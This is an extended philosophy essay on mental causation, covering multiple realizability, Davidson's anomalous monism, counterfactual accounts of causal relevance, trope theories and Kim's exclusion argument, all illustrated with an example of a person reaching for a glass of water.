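Kim suggests that pain could be a disjunctive property, the property of having the human realizer, the canine realizer or one of the others. He argues that functionalists are already committed to this, because if exactly three properties play the role of pain, then having some property that plays the role is just having one of those three. The other possibility is that "pain" expresses a concept but picks out no property in nature. There would still be pains, just as there are tables although no science has laws about tables. On this view, Mara and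 a Martian would both satisfy our concept of believing that the glass holds water, without sharing a property that the concept names.

Neither possibility gives the reductionist quite what she wanted. Every believer has the disjunctive property, but it may not be a physical kind. Tiehen, in *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, points out that being an electron or a neutrino is not a fundamental type, though being an electron and being a neutrino each are. In the same way, a disjunction of physical types need not be a physical type, so one can accept Kim's disjunction and remain a nonreductive materialist. Kim's derivation is also open to challenge, because a list of the properties that play the role in our world may omit some that would play it under other laws of nature, whereas "some state or other that plays the role" covers them all. At most, then, the functional property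 and the disjunction are coextensive as a matter of natural law, which is all that Kim's argument against general psychological kinds requires.

### The trouble with jade

Jade is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once took it to be one. Kim asks us to imagine that we have seen millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about the color of nephrite, so we should no longer think we have good evidence that jade is green. A law should be projectible, meaning that observed cases give us reason to expect the same of the next one. "Jade is green" fails this test, and Kim concludes that jade is not a scientific kind.

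Block gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 patients who have arthritis but not lupus. Each of them also has arthritis or lupus. If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus. An "or" causes this problem only when it joins unlike things. All emeralds are African or non-African, and we can still generalize about emeralds, because African emeralds resemble the others in the ways that matter.

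Kim thinks that the realizers of a mental state differ from one another in this way, as advocates of multiple realization themselves insist. Suppose we have good evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is presumably true because of how human brains work, and Martian brains work differently, so we seem to have no reason to expect it of Martians. If the list of realizers is too varied to support laws, and pain occurs exactly when something on the list does, then pain cannot support laws either. But if pain does support laws, so should the list, and Fodor has no reason left to refuse to reduce pain to it.

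Kim also argues more directly from his principle that mental states inherit the causal powers of their realizers. If scientific kinds group things with similar causal powers, then instances of a mental state with different realizers belong to different kinds. A general psychology would then be a collection of separate psychologies, one for each type of structure. Kim says that psychology would remain "scientific, though perhaps not a science".

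### How a mixed kind could support laws

Fodor answered Kim in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*. According to Block, he distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain is open because there could be silicon pains even if there are none. Block rightly thinks that this distinction, if anything, helps Kim, since an open-ended list looks even less likely to support predictions than a list of two minerals. To keep the laws of psychology, Fodor needs to explain why such different realizers would behave alike.

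Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes its title from a question Fodor raised in reply to Kim and admitted he did not know how to answer. Loewer finds that Fodor wavers between treating the independence of the special sciences as epistemological and treating it as metaphysical. If the independence is only epistemological, we need psychology because we could never work out from physics what Mara will do. That would make her belief indispensable to us, but it would not make it a cause of anything.

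Block tries to explain why different realizers might behave alike. The laws of nature limit the ways of making anything that can think or see, and things that meet the same constraints will have something in common. A teacup can think in a Disney film but not in the real world, because it lacks the necessary structure. Similarly, an eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough. Selection, learning and deliberate design also favour some results over others, whatever the materials.

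Block therefore expects different realizers to share some properties but not others. For the first kind, he cites the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how animals generalize. A creature that has enjoyed one fruit will try others, but is less likely to try them the less similar they are. Shepard found that the probability of generalizing falls exponentially with distance in a psychological space, for tasks as different as colour perception in pigeons and the recognition of Morse code by people. He also showed that, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a good engineer would build in this curve. But Block would not expect another species to share an oddity that American air force dentists noticed in the Second World War. Pilots in unpressurized planes felt old dental pains again because their expanding sinuses stimulated the lining of the nose.

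Mara's case shows the difference. If people who want a drink and believe that a glass holds water reach for it, we may reasonably expect Martians to do the same, because thirsty creatures whose beliefs did not guide them to water would not survive long. We have much less reason to expect Martians to take half a second to start moving because the people in our sample do. Block concludes that a property can be a kind for some purposes and not for others, and that being a kind is a matter of degree. This seems to be the best reply to the jade argument, though he concedes that nobody knows how tight the constraints on thinkers are, or therefore how far Kim is wrong.

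### What brains show

More recent critics have questioned whether multiple realization happens at all, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that neuroscientists, who often compare species, could hardly work as they do if it were common. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of many mammals by the arrangement of its cells and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Later researchers learned much about human vision by studying macaques. Bechtel and Mundale also suspected that many supposed examples of multiple realization would disappear if philosophers described mental states and brains at the same level of detail. Philosophers describe hunger so coarsely that people and octopuses share it, but they describe brains so finely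 that hardly any two are alike. However, most of the neuroscientists' comparisons are between mammals, which inherited similar brains, so they tell us much less about octopuses.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), proposed a test for when a difference in realizers counts. Two corkscrews of different colours do not realize being a corkscrew in different ways, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A single-lever corkscrew and a winged one might. For two brains to realize a mental kind differently, they must belong to the same psychological kind but to different neuroscientific kinds. The neural differences must also contribute to the psychological ability the brains share, and must not simply match a psychological difference between them. If one person remembers faster than another because her synapses are quicker, their memories differ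 slightly in psychology as well as in neural basis, so this is not multiple realization.

One candidate for multiple realization comes from the nerve cells that control part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, built a computer model of this circuit with three neurons that fire in turn. They combined five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third with different strengths for the seven synapses between them, which gave 20,250,000 networks. About 450,000 of these, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some of these 450,000 had nearly the same rhythm but very different synapses and cell properties.

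The differences pass part of Polger and Shapiro's test, because synapses help to produce the rhythm. But all the networks have the same wiring plan, and a neuroscientist might well count them as one kind of circuit with different settings. The rhythm is also a neural property, so if Mara's belief were a pattern of firing, an identity theorist could identify the belief with that pattern and let the synapses vary. And a stomach rhythm is not about anything, so the model cannot show that two different circuits could carry the same content.

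Mriganka Sur's group came closer to an example involving a state with content by rerouting nerves in newborn ferrets, so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed clusters by preferred angle, as cells in visual cortex do. *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) describes ferrets that were rewired on one side of the brain and trained to respond differently to lights and sounds. When lights appeared in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, not the one for sounds. They could also tell striped patterns apart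 with the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with a normal one.

So the location of a piece of cortex does not settle whether it serves sight or hearing. But a difference in location need not be a difference in kind, and the rewired cortex had developed much of the organization of visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly than normal, and the ferrets saw less well, which may be the sort of matching difference that Polger and Shapiro exclude from multiple realization. The experiments fit Block's suggestion that there are only a few ways to build something that sees. They leave open whether the same belief about a glass could be realized by different neural kinds in two creatures.

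### What different believers share

Suppose that Mara, her brother and a Martian all want a drink, believe that the glass holds water and reach for it, but that different physical states realize this desire and belief in each of them. On Kim's view, states of three different causal kinds then move their arms, and the generalization that covers all three cases needs a new basis. We constantly rely on such generalizations to predict what strangers will do from what they believe, without knowing anything about their neurons.

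The shared causal role is one candidate for this basis, but reaching for the glass is part of that role, so the generalization would be nearly true by definition. Block's appeal to selection and learning does better, because it explains why creatures with different insides act alike. But Block doubts that this makes the shared property a cause. Pens are alike in many ways because people design them for writing, so after seeing a few, we can safely predict that the next one will not dissolve in its ink. It does not follow that being a pen keeps it from dissolving. Similarly, the belief content that Mara, her brother and the Martian share can explain why all three reach for the glass only if it does more than group them together the way "pen" groups pens.

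## Davidson's materialism and causing in virtue of content

Donald Davidson's materialism concerns single events. When Mara looks at the glass and comes to believe that it holds water, her coming to believe this is a physical event, whatever goes on in others who come to believe the same thing. The view therefore does not require Mara, her brother and the Martian to have any physical property in common. Davidson called it anomalous monism in *Mental Events* (1970). It is a monism because it counts mental events as physical, and it is anomalous, or lawless, because it denies that strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

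### Three principles and an identity

Davidson derived the view from three principles:

1. Some mental events interact causally with physical events.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law allows anyone to predict or explain a mental event.

A strict law has no exceptions, because it includes every condition that could prevent the effect. "Thirsty people who think a glass holds water reach for it" is not strict, since Mara might not reach for the glass if she is waiting for someone to finish a toast or has a cramp in her arm. A law that gives only a probability can still be strict if no further information would improve the prediction.

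The principles seem to conflict. If Mara's belief caused her to reach, the second principle requires a strict law covering both events, and the third seems to rule one out. Davidson replies that causation holds between events however we describe them, but a law covers events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, but no law of engineering mentions newsworthiness. Similarly, the law that covers Mara's belief and her reach need not mention beliefs.

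The identity of mental and physical events then follows:

1. Mara's coming to believe that the glass holds water caused her arm to move.
2. So some strict law covers these two events, under some descriptions.
3. That law contains no mental terms.
4. Only physics can supply strict laws without mental terms.
5. So Mara's coming to believe has a physical description, and any event with a physical description is a physical event.

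Identity theorists had usually expected to find correlations between kinds of mental and physical events before identifying them. Davidson's argument needs no such correlations, so it could convince someone who doesn't know which event in Mara's brain is her belief. But two of its steps are open to doubt. Davidson at first assumed that causes require strict laws. He later argued that only descriptions that figure in laws pick out real changes, which is why nobody now explains an illness by a change in the four humours. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, laws with exceptions could distinguish real changes from spurious ones just as well. The fourth step also depends on the completeness of the physical. If the physical is not complete, another science might supply the strict law.

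Davidson added that the mental supervenes on the physical. This seems to bring back strict laws, since any event physically just like Mara's would have to be a belief with the same content. He replied in 1993 that he meant a weak kind of supervenience, which holds throughout the actual world. In a world with a different history or different laws of nature, the same physical properties might go with different mental properties, or none. He also suggested that particular links between the physical and the mental hold only when other things are equal.

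### Why rationality rules out strict laws

The third principle needs the most defence. Davidson begins by considering attempts to define beliefs by behaviour. For example, we might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "yes" when someone asks him whether there is. This works only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant to answer it, and these conditions are all mental. Similarly, Mara's reach is a sign that she thinks the glass holds water only if she wants a drink and is not, for example, clearing the table. However many conditions we add, the list will still contain mental terms.

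Davidson thinks this happens because we cannot assign beliefs one at a time. We look for the beliefs, desires and intentions that together make the best sense of what a person says and does, which requires us to find her largely consistent and largely right about the world. He regards this as necessary rather than generous, because if we attributed enough confusion to Mara, we would lose our grounds for saying that her thoughts were about water, or about anything else.

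Davidson compares this requirement of rationality with the rule that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect our measurements or decide that the rods were not rigid, because we could not assign lengths without the rule. Rationality plays a similar part in assigning beliefs, and Davidson holds that it has "no echo" in physics (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

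Suppose it were a strict law that anyone in neural state N believes that the glass in front of her holds water. A scan that showed N would then settle what Mara believed. But if she sprinkled the liquid over her chips and asked for more vinegar, we would have good reason to think that she had never taken it for water. To keep the law, we would have to set aside the kind of evidence we rely on to attribute any belief. If we followed that evidence instead, the law would have an exception. Davidson concludes that no strict laws can connect the mental and the physical as long as we think of people as rational.

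Davidson admitted that this was not a proof. He later conceded that all systems of measurement, not just the assignment of beliefs, involve an interdependent whole. Physicists have found laws relating a rod's length to its temperature, although each quantity has its own rules. So Davidson needs rationality to differ from the rules of measurement in some way that prevents laws linking mental and physical states.

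Kim tried to identify the difference in 1985. Anyone who believes that p, and that p implies q, ought to believe that q, and Kim takes this to be a necessary truth about believers. If strict laws tied each of these beliefs to a physical state, we could derive the connection between the beliefs from a law of physics. But the laws of physics could have been different, so the connection would no longer be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim's principle partly describes what believers do, which would make it a strict psychological law, and Davidson says there can be no such laws. Davidson's case seems strong as an account of why we would never fully trust a proposed law linking N with a belief, but weaker as a reason to think that no such law is true.

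### The charge that content is idle

Frederick Stoutland (1980), Ted Honderich (1982) and Ernest Sosa (1984) accepted the argument for the sake of discussion and asked what causal role it left for content. They concluded that if only physical laws cover Mara's belief and her reach, the belief causes the reach in virtue of its physical properties alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes Honderich's example of a piece of green fruit on a scale. The fruit's weight, not its colour, moves the pointer. He proposed that this is because a strict law connects the movement with the weight but not with the colour. If a property is causally relevant only when it figures in a strict law, no mental property is causally relevant.

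Sosa's example, quoted in *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism* (Šuster 2001), is closer to Mara's case. A gunshot kills someone. The shot is a loud noise, so a loud noise kills the victim. But its loudness has nothing to do with the death, since the victim would have died even if the gun had had a silencer. Sosa then imagines reaching out his hand from a sudden desire to quench his thirst, where the desire is a neurological event. He says his hand would still have moved if that event had been neurologically the same but had not been a desire.

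Honderich's proposal goes further than anything in Davidson's principles. They imply that a cause must have some property that figures in a strict law, but a necessary condition for an effect need not be what produces it. Being born, for example, is necessary for talking but does not explain how anyone talks. Honderich's standard also implies that a match never lights because someone struck it, since striking matches does not figure in physicists' strictest laws. If we reject that conclusion, the absence of strict laws about beliefs cannot by itself show that beliefs are causally idle. Sosa's argument is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what would have happened if the cause had kept its physical properties and lost its mental ones.

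### A counterfactual test

In 1987 Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered the charge with a test for when one property of a cause is relevant to a property of its effect. Let c be Mara's coming to believe that the glass holds water, and e the movement of her arm. Let F be the property of being a belief that the glass holds water, and G the property of being a reach for the glass. Then F is relevant to G if:

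1. c causes e.
2. c has F, and e has G.
3. If c had not had F, e would not have had G.
4. c's having F and e's having G are logically and metaphysically independent.

Mara's belief meets the first condition if Davidson is right that it is a physical cause, and it plainly meets the second. To test the third, we consider the possible situations most like the actual one in which c either lacks F or does not happen at all. If Mara had not believed that the glass held water, she would presumably have left it alone. The fourth condition excludes properties that are logically connected with the effect, such as the property of causing a reach. Mara's belief meets this condition too, because she could believe that the glass holds water without reaching for it, and could reach for it without believing that.

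The test gives the right answer about the meaning of the soprano's words, which fails the third condition. The test is also compatible with anomalous monism. Davidson rules out strict laws about beliefs, but not rough ones, and rough laws are enough to support the claim about Mara. Similarly, we can be confident that a match would not have lit if no one had struck it, although the law connecting striking with lighting has many exceptions.

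But the smoke from the fire that melted the wax also passes the test. We might exclude such cases by adding a fifth condition, that no other property of c screens off F. A property screens off F if e would still have had G even if c had kept that property but lacked F. LePore and Loewer concede that Mara's belief fails this stricter test, because her arm would still have moved if the event in her brain had been N but not a belief about water.

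However, they argue the stricter test is unreasonable, because N fails it too. If c had been the same belief without being N, a slightly different neural state would have realized it, and Mara would still have reached. So the belief screens off N as much as N screens off the belief, and no one wants to say that the state of her brain was irrelevant. LePore and Loewer make the same point about a hurricane that floods a town's streets. If its molecules had moved in a slightly different pattern, the streets would still have flooded, but the movement of the molecules was surely relevant.

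Šuster thinks they remove the neural property in the wrong way. To find out whether a stone's mass helped to break a bottle, we imagine the mass gone, or very different, and keep everything else as similar as we can. If we only imagined the stone a gram lighter, and tested other properties by equally small changes, nearly every property would count as irrelevant. If we remove Mara's neural properties thoroughly, no event remains to move her arm, whereas if we remove the content just as thoroughly, the neural activity remains and her arm still goes up, so the two cases are not symmetrical.

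But it may be impossible to remove the content alone. Most nonreductive materialists think that mental properties supervene on physical ones in every possible world. If so, anything that has N, along with everything else physical that fixes the content, must be a belief about water, and it makes no sense to ask what it would have caused without that content. Šuster replies that philosophers already imagine small breaches of natural law to show that a falling barometer does not cause a storm. This reply is not enough against someone who thinks that N guarantees the belief with more than natural necessity. It has more force against Davidson, since his weak supervenience allows worlds in which N occurs without the belief.

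Louise Antony objected to the symmetry in 1991 on different grounds. She argued that if we take away the event's physical properties and leave only its being a certain belief, an anomalous monist cannot say what it would have caused, because mental properties that fall under no laws put no limits on what causes what. LePore and Loewer need at least a rough law to conclude that the belief would cause the reach in that situation, so their dispute with her depends on whether Davidson's view allows such laws.

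Even if he can, the test may not show that Mara's belief helps cause her to reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim and others ask what makes it true that she would not have reached without the belief. If the answer is that without the belief she would have lacked N, and that N moves her arm, the belief itself seems to contribute nothing to the movement. This is the smoke problem again, except that the belief depends on N more closely than smoke depends on fire.

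### Laws with exceptions

Fodor thought in 1989 that LePore and Loewer had settled for too weak a role for mental properties. He wanted mental properties to be sufficient for their effects, and saw no reason to ask for more than that. He thought that laws with exceptions could provide this sufficiency. One such law is that if someone wants something, believes she can get it by a certain action, and judges that action best, then, other things being equal, she will intend to do it and do it. So if Mara wants a drink, believes she can get one by reaching for the glass, and judges that best, these states are together enough to make her reach, other things being equal.

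One worry, mentioned in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "other things being equal" might just mean "unless it doesn't happen", which would make the law empty. This worry does not seem fatal. A geologist who says that rivers wear away their banks, other things being equal, can usually explain why a particular bank survived. We can usually do the same for Mara, for example by pointing out that her arm was in a sling. The encyclopedia also mentions the worry that we may not need psychological laws at all. On one account, we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would do.

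It is less clear that Davidson can use Fodor's proposal. Davidson thought in 1993 that he could, and Brian McLaughlin had already defended him in this way, but Fodor, Antony and Kim doubted it. In *Mental Events*, Davidson had distinguished two kinds of rough generalization. We can hope to make some precise by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, as physicists do. Others give us reason to think that there is a precise law, but one we could state only in different terms. He put generalizations linking the mental with the physical in this second group. So when thirsty people keep reaching for what they take to be water, this is evidence that some strict law covers each case, but not one that mentions thirst or water. Davidson's rough laws therefore support the claim that Mara's belief caused her reach, but they do not show that it did so because of its content.

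Fodor's position avoids this difficulty because he does not think that all causation depends on strict laws in Davidson's sense. But he still has to explain why the psychological law holds. If it holds only because the realizers of beliefs and desires move people's arms, then content is sufficient for the reach, other things being equal, only in the way that a falling barometer is sufficient for a storm, which it does not cause.

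### Davidson's reply in "Thinking Causes"

Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes" (1993). He borrowed from the defences above, but his main reply was that the critics had misunderstood causation, because events do not cause things in virtue of their properties. For Davidson, "mental" and "physical" mark different ways of describing an event, and "redescribing an event cannot change what it causes" (quoted in Liu 2001, *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the critics' question with asking whether an event had its effect because of its description in English or its description in German.

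Kim, McLaughlin and Sosa replied that this misses the point. They agreed that mental events cause physical events, but asked whether their being mental had anything to do with it. They seem to be right. Even someone who distrusts talk of properties has to admit that the soprano's pitch was relevant to the glass shattering in a way that the meaning of her words was not.

Davidson can treat the difference as one between explanations. "She sang a very high note" explains why the glass broke, but "she sang a plea" does not. "Mara thought it was water" explains why she reached, because it shows what made reaching sensible. If we asked her why she reached and she described the activity in her motor cortex, she would not have told us what we wanted to know. But her belief and desire also explain why the glass rose to her lips, and a glass's movement is not an action we can show to be sensible. Here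 we seem to be citing the belief as part of what moved the glass, and the appeal to a special kind of understanding does not explain how the belief's content could help move it.

"Thinking Causes" also argues from supervenience. If two events differ in their mental properties, they also differ in their physical properties, and physical properties make a difference to what events cause. Davidson infers that mental properties make a difference too. This gets the dependence backwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects. If one grid of dots is symmetrical and another is not, their dots must be arranged differently, but the symmetry did not cause the dots to be where they are. Likewise, if Mara had believed something else, her brain would have been different, but it does not follow that what she believed made her brain the way it was.

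### Property instances as causes

Some philosophers have tried to keep Davidson's identity claim while making causes more specific than whole events. David Robb and John Heil take causes to be tropes, which are particular instances of properties. The redness of one tomato is a different trope from the redness of the tomato beside it, even if the two match exactly. On this view, Mara's believing that the glass holds water and her having N are a single trope, and that trope moves her arm. Her believing therefore doesn't compete with a separate neural cause. Mental types may still differ from physical types, since the same belief in her brother could be a trope of a different neural kind.

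In a related proposal from 1986, Cynthia and Graham Macdonald argued that only instances of properties, not the properties themselves, cause anything. On their view, a mental property is causally relevant through any instance of it that is also an instance of a physical property that figures in a strict law.

This goes beyond Davidson, because the cause is now a particular way that Mara is, rather than an event with many unrelated features. But its defenders have to say when two properties share an instance. If the meaning and pitch of the soprano's song shared an instance, the meaning would have helped to break the glass. They can reply that pitch and meaning are separable, as the nonsense syllable shows, whereas N guarantees the belief. The defence then depends on that guarantee, which the identity of instances does not supply.

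Critics also raise their earlier objection against these new causes. Suppose one trope moved Mara's arm. It resembles some other tropes in its neural character, and it resembles her brother's in being a belief about water. Critics ask whether it moved her arm because of the first resemblance, the second, or both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Macdonalds showed at most that mental instances have effects, not that their being mental matters to any effect. They later acknowledged this and added an account of how mental properties explain behaviour.

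A defender of tropes can reject the question of which feature of a trope caused the effect. An event has many properties, but a trope is just one way of being, so it has no further features to choose among. This reply is fair if Mara's trope could not have existed without being about water. But if the same neural trope could have had a different content, perhaps because she had grown up somewhere else, then being about water is something more than the trope itself, and we can ask whether it made any difference to her arm's movement.

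So token identity, whether of events or tropes, makes Mara's belief a cause of her reach. But it also makes the soprano's plea a cause of the glass breaking, because the plea was the sound that broke it. If Mara's belief moved her arm because it was about water, its content must be tied to its physical properties more closely than the song's meaning was to its pitch.

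## The exclusion argument against irreducible mental causes

Most nonreductive materialists believe in such a tie. In their view, some physical property of Mara's guarantees that she believes the glass holds water. Jaegwon Kim argued that this tie creates a new difficulty. If a physical property is enough for the belief, it also seems to be enough for the belief's effects, which leaves nothing for the belief itself to cause. According to Bennett, Kim took the problem from a 1968 paper by Norman Malcolm. Kim refined it in the 1980s and 90s and later extended it into what he called the supervenience argument.

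### From belief to intention to arm

Kim begins with one mental state causing another. Suppose Mara's belief that the glass holds water causes her to intend to reach for it, leaving aside the contribution of her thirst. Let M be the property of having the belief and M* the property of having the intention. Each has a physical base, a physical property that guarantees it. Let N be the base of M, and N* the base of M*.

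We can draw this as a square, with M at the top left, M* at the top right, N below M and N* below M*. A line runs up each side to show that the lower property guarantees the upper one. These lines do not stand for causation, since N and M are present at the same time. An arrow along the top, from M to M*, stands for the mental causation we hope to keep. The first stage of the argument adds a diagonal arrow from M down to N*:

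1. M causes M*.
2. M* has a physical base, N*, which is enough for M*.
3. So Mara's intention seems to owe its existence both to her belief and to N*.
4. The natural way to reconcile these is to say that her belief brings about the intention by bringing about N*.
5. So M causes N*.

"M causes N*" means that an instance of M causes an instance of N*. The reasoning is similar for a grid of dots, where we can make the pattern symmetrical only by moving the dots.

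The second stage adds an arrow along the bottom, from N to N*, and then removes the diagonal one:

6. M also has a physical base, N, which is enough for M.
7. Since N is enough for M, and M is enough for N*, N is enough for N* and counts as a cause of it.
8. M and N are distinct.
9. N* is not overdetermined, as a death is when two marksmen each fire a fatal shot.
10. No effect has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined.
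11. So M and N cannot both cause N*.
12. If we struck out N, N* would still need a physical cause, because the physical is complete, and that cause would compete with M in turn.
13. So M does not cause N*.

This contradicts step 5, so a nonreductive materialist who accepts the other steps has to give up the assumption that Mara's belief caused her intention. The second stage also applies directly to her reach if we let N* be the contraction of the muscles in her arm.

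Step 3 is questionable. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) replies that a nonreductive materialist expects a mental state to have both an earlier cause and a present physical base, and sees no tension between them. But Block does not dispute step 5, and the argument hardly depends on how Kim derives it. In *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, Corry (2013) points out that almost anyone who thinks mental states have effects already thinks that an intention can raise an arm, which is a physical effect.

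Step 7 causes more trouble. Corry argues that no account of causation supports both it and step 10. If a cause is whatever is sufficient for its effect by the laws of nature, step 7 follows but step 10 is false. For example, a beam of electrons splits in two when it passes through a suitably uneven magnetic field, because electrons have a property called spin one-half. Every particle with exactly the mass of an electron also has spin one-half, apparently by law, so having that mass is sufficient for the split too. Both properties are sufficient for the same effect, but the case is unlike that of two marksmen. If causation is instead some stronger relation for which step 10 holds, we cannot infer that N causes N* merely because N is sufficient for M.

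Kim's later version avoids this difficulty by dropping steps 6 and 7 and inferring directly from completeness that N* has a physical cause. The argument then depends on the evidence for completeness, which is good but inductive.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

Bennett restates the problem as a set of five claims, without deciding in advance which of them is false:

| Claim | What it says | Who gives it up |
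|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Mental properties, and perhaps mental events, are distinct from physical ones | Reductive materialists |
| Completeness | Every physical occurrence has a sufficient physical cause | Dualists who follow Descartes |
| Efficacy | Some mental events have physical effects, and some have them in virtue of their mental properties | Epiphenomenalists |
| Nonoverdetermination | Mental causes and physical causes do not regularly overdetermine their effects | A few dualists |
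| Exclusion | No effect has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined | Bennett and many other nonreductive materialists |

Suppose Mara's belief is enough, in the circumstances, to make her arm rise. By Completeness, something physical is also enough. By Distinctness, these are two causes, so Exclusion implies that the rising of her arm is overdetermined. The same would hold for everything anyone does because of a belief, but Nonoverdetermination rules out such widespread overdetermination. The clash doesn't require determinism, and Bennett notes that little changes if physical causes only fix the probability of their effects.

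Each response to the argument explains Mara's reach differently. A reductive materialist says it had one cause, which was both a belief and a brain state. A follower of Descartes says the physical causes in her brain were insufficient at some point and her mind supplied the missing cause. An epiphenomenalist says her brain moved her arm and her belief had no effect on the movement. A dualist could also say, as Mills did in 1996, that the belief and the brain state were each sufficient, and that her arm would have risen if either had occurred without the other. Those who reject Exclusion agree that there were two sufficient causes but say they were too closely related for this to be a coincidence.

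### Two uses of the argument

David Papineau and others use the exclusion argument against dualists to show that the mind is physical, while Kim uses it against nonreductive materialists to show that mental properties are identical with physical ones. Nonreductive materialists generally welcome the argument against dualism, but if they tell the dualist that a physical cause excludes a distinct mental one, Kim can make the same objection to them.

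Bennett thinks nonreductive materialists can consistently accept the first use and resist the second, because dualists mean more by "distinct." When nonreductive materialists say that Mara's belief is distinct from her physical properties, they mean only that the two are not identical. Dualists also mean that the physical properties could have occurred without the belief. Bennett argues that this difference gives nonreductive materialists a reason to reject Exclusion that dualists do not have. She does not say that the argument refutes dualism, since a dualist can deny Completeness without contradiction. But many dualists today, including David Chalmers, accept Completeness.

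Bennett also points out that one can answer the exclusion argument by showing that one of the five claims is false, or that all five are compatible, without explaining how beliefs cause anything. She compares the mental to a worker who may have the right skills but finds no job openings. An answer to the exclusion argument shows that there is an opening, but whether a belief has the right skills is a separate problem.

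The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such problem for functionalists. If a property consists only in causing a certain effect, then saying that it caused that effect is like saying that whatever causes reaching causes reaching. A reply to Kim could succeed completely without resolving this difficulty or the worry that Mara's belief is about water partly because of her past. So an answer to the exclusion argument would remove one reason for thinking that content couldn't move her arm, but we should not expect it to establish that content does. Bennett also accepts that materialists cannot give beliefs causal powers independent of the physical. She regards this as a consequence of materialism, whether or not the exclusion argument works.

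### Does the argument prove too much?

Kim's argument does not depend on M being mental. Any property that has several possible physical realizers, and so is not identical with any one of them, seems to lose its effects in the same way. Biology and geology include many such properties. Birds' wings have feathers and bats' wings are stretched skin, but biologists say that both animals stay in the air because they have wings. Sandstone and pumice both absorb water because they are porous, though they are made of different materials. If the exclusion argument is sound, a stone's porosity apparently plays no part in its absorbing anything.

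Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker, among others, find this encouraging. They argue that something must be wrong with the argument, because we are sure that wings and porosity have effects. Louise Antony replies that we cannot take the causal powers of such properties for granted, because they too have to fit our best metaphysics. The comparison still gives us good reason to think that at least one of the five claims is false, but we can't tell from it which one. A reductionist can say that Distinctness is false in geology as well as in psychology, since the porosity of a particular stone is just the arrangement of its grains.

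Block extends the objection. Mara's mental properties supervene on neural ones, which supervene on biochemical ones, which supervene on atomic ones, and so on. If each property loses its effects to the one beneath it, all causal powers drain down to the lowest level of physics. This is already hard to believe, and physics may have no lowest level. Block cites the physicist Hans Dehmelt's suggestion that particles might consist of smaller particles without end. In that case, every apparent cause would lose its effects to a lower one, so nothing would cause anything.

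Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using this reasoning to argue in court that nobody knows whether cancer ever kills anyone, because physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level. This conclusion is absurd, and Block blames the exclusion principle. One objection is that endless levels are only a sceptic's fantasy, like the idea that the world began five seconds ago with all its apparent history in place. Block replies that physicists treat the question as open. Besides, our evidence that cancer kills would be worthless if the world were five seconds old, but as good as before if matter turned out to be endlessly divisible.

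### Kim's reply about levels and orders

Kim had anticipated part of this objection in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), the book that Block was criticizing. He distinguished levels of objects from orders of properties. Mara is on a higher level than her cells, which are on a higher level than their molecules. But M and N are both properties of Mara, so they are on the same level, even if M is of a higher order. If N excludes M, the effects attributed to M are caused by another of Mara's properties, not by properties of her cells or molecules.

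Kim also holds that whole objects have causal powers that their parts lack. Mara's full glass can keep a napkin from blowing away, which none of its molecules could do alone. The glass can do this because of what Kim calls a micro-based property. An object has such a property if it consists entirely of non-overlapping parts a₁, …, aₙ such that

P₁(a₁) & … & Pₙ(aₙ) & R(a₁, …, aₙ).

Each part of the glass has a certain property, and the parts stand in a certain relation to one another. Kim says that the glass's micro-based property is identical with this arrangement, so there is no separate lower-level property to exclude it as a cause.

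Block grants that this stops causal powers from draining out of Mara into her molecules. But his worry is about properties, and Mara herself has biochemical and atomic properties as well as neural ones. Kim has to answer that these properties are identical at every level. If N is a biochemical arrangement, and that arrangement is an atomic one, then N still has its effects.

Block doubts that there are enough such identities. He imagines a brain that is the exact mirror image of a normal one. It would obey the same neurological laws, but its molecules would be chemically different, and an ordinary melatonin pill would affect it differently. If Mara's brain and its mirror image could both have N, then N is not identical with the chemical arrangement in either. The exclusion argument would then rule out N as a cause in favor of chemistry, just as it ruled out M in favor of N. Rigidity raises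 the same problem outside the brain. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both obey the same laws of motion while they stay rigid.

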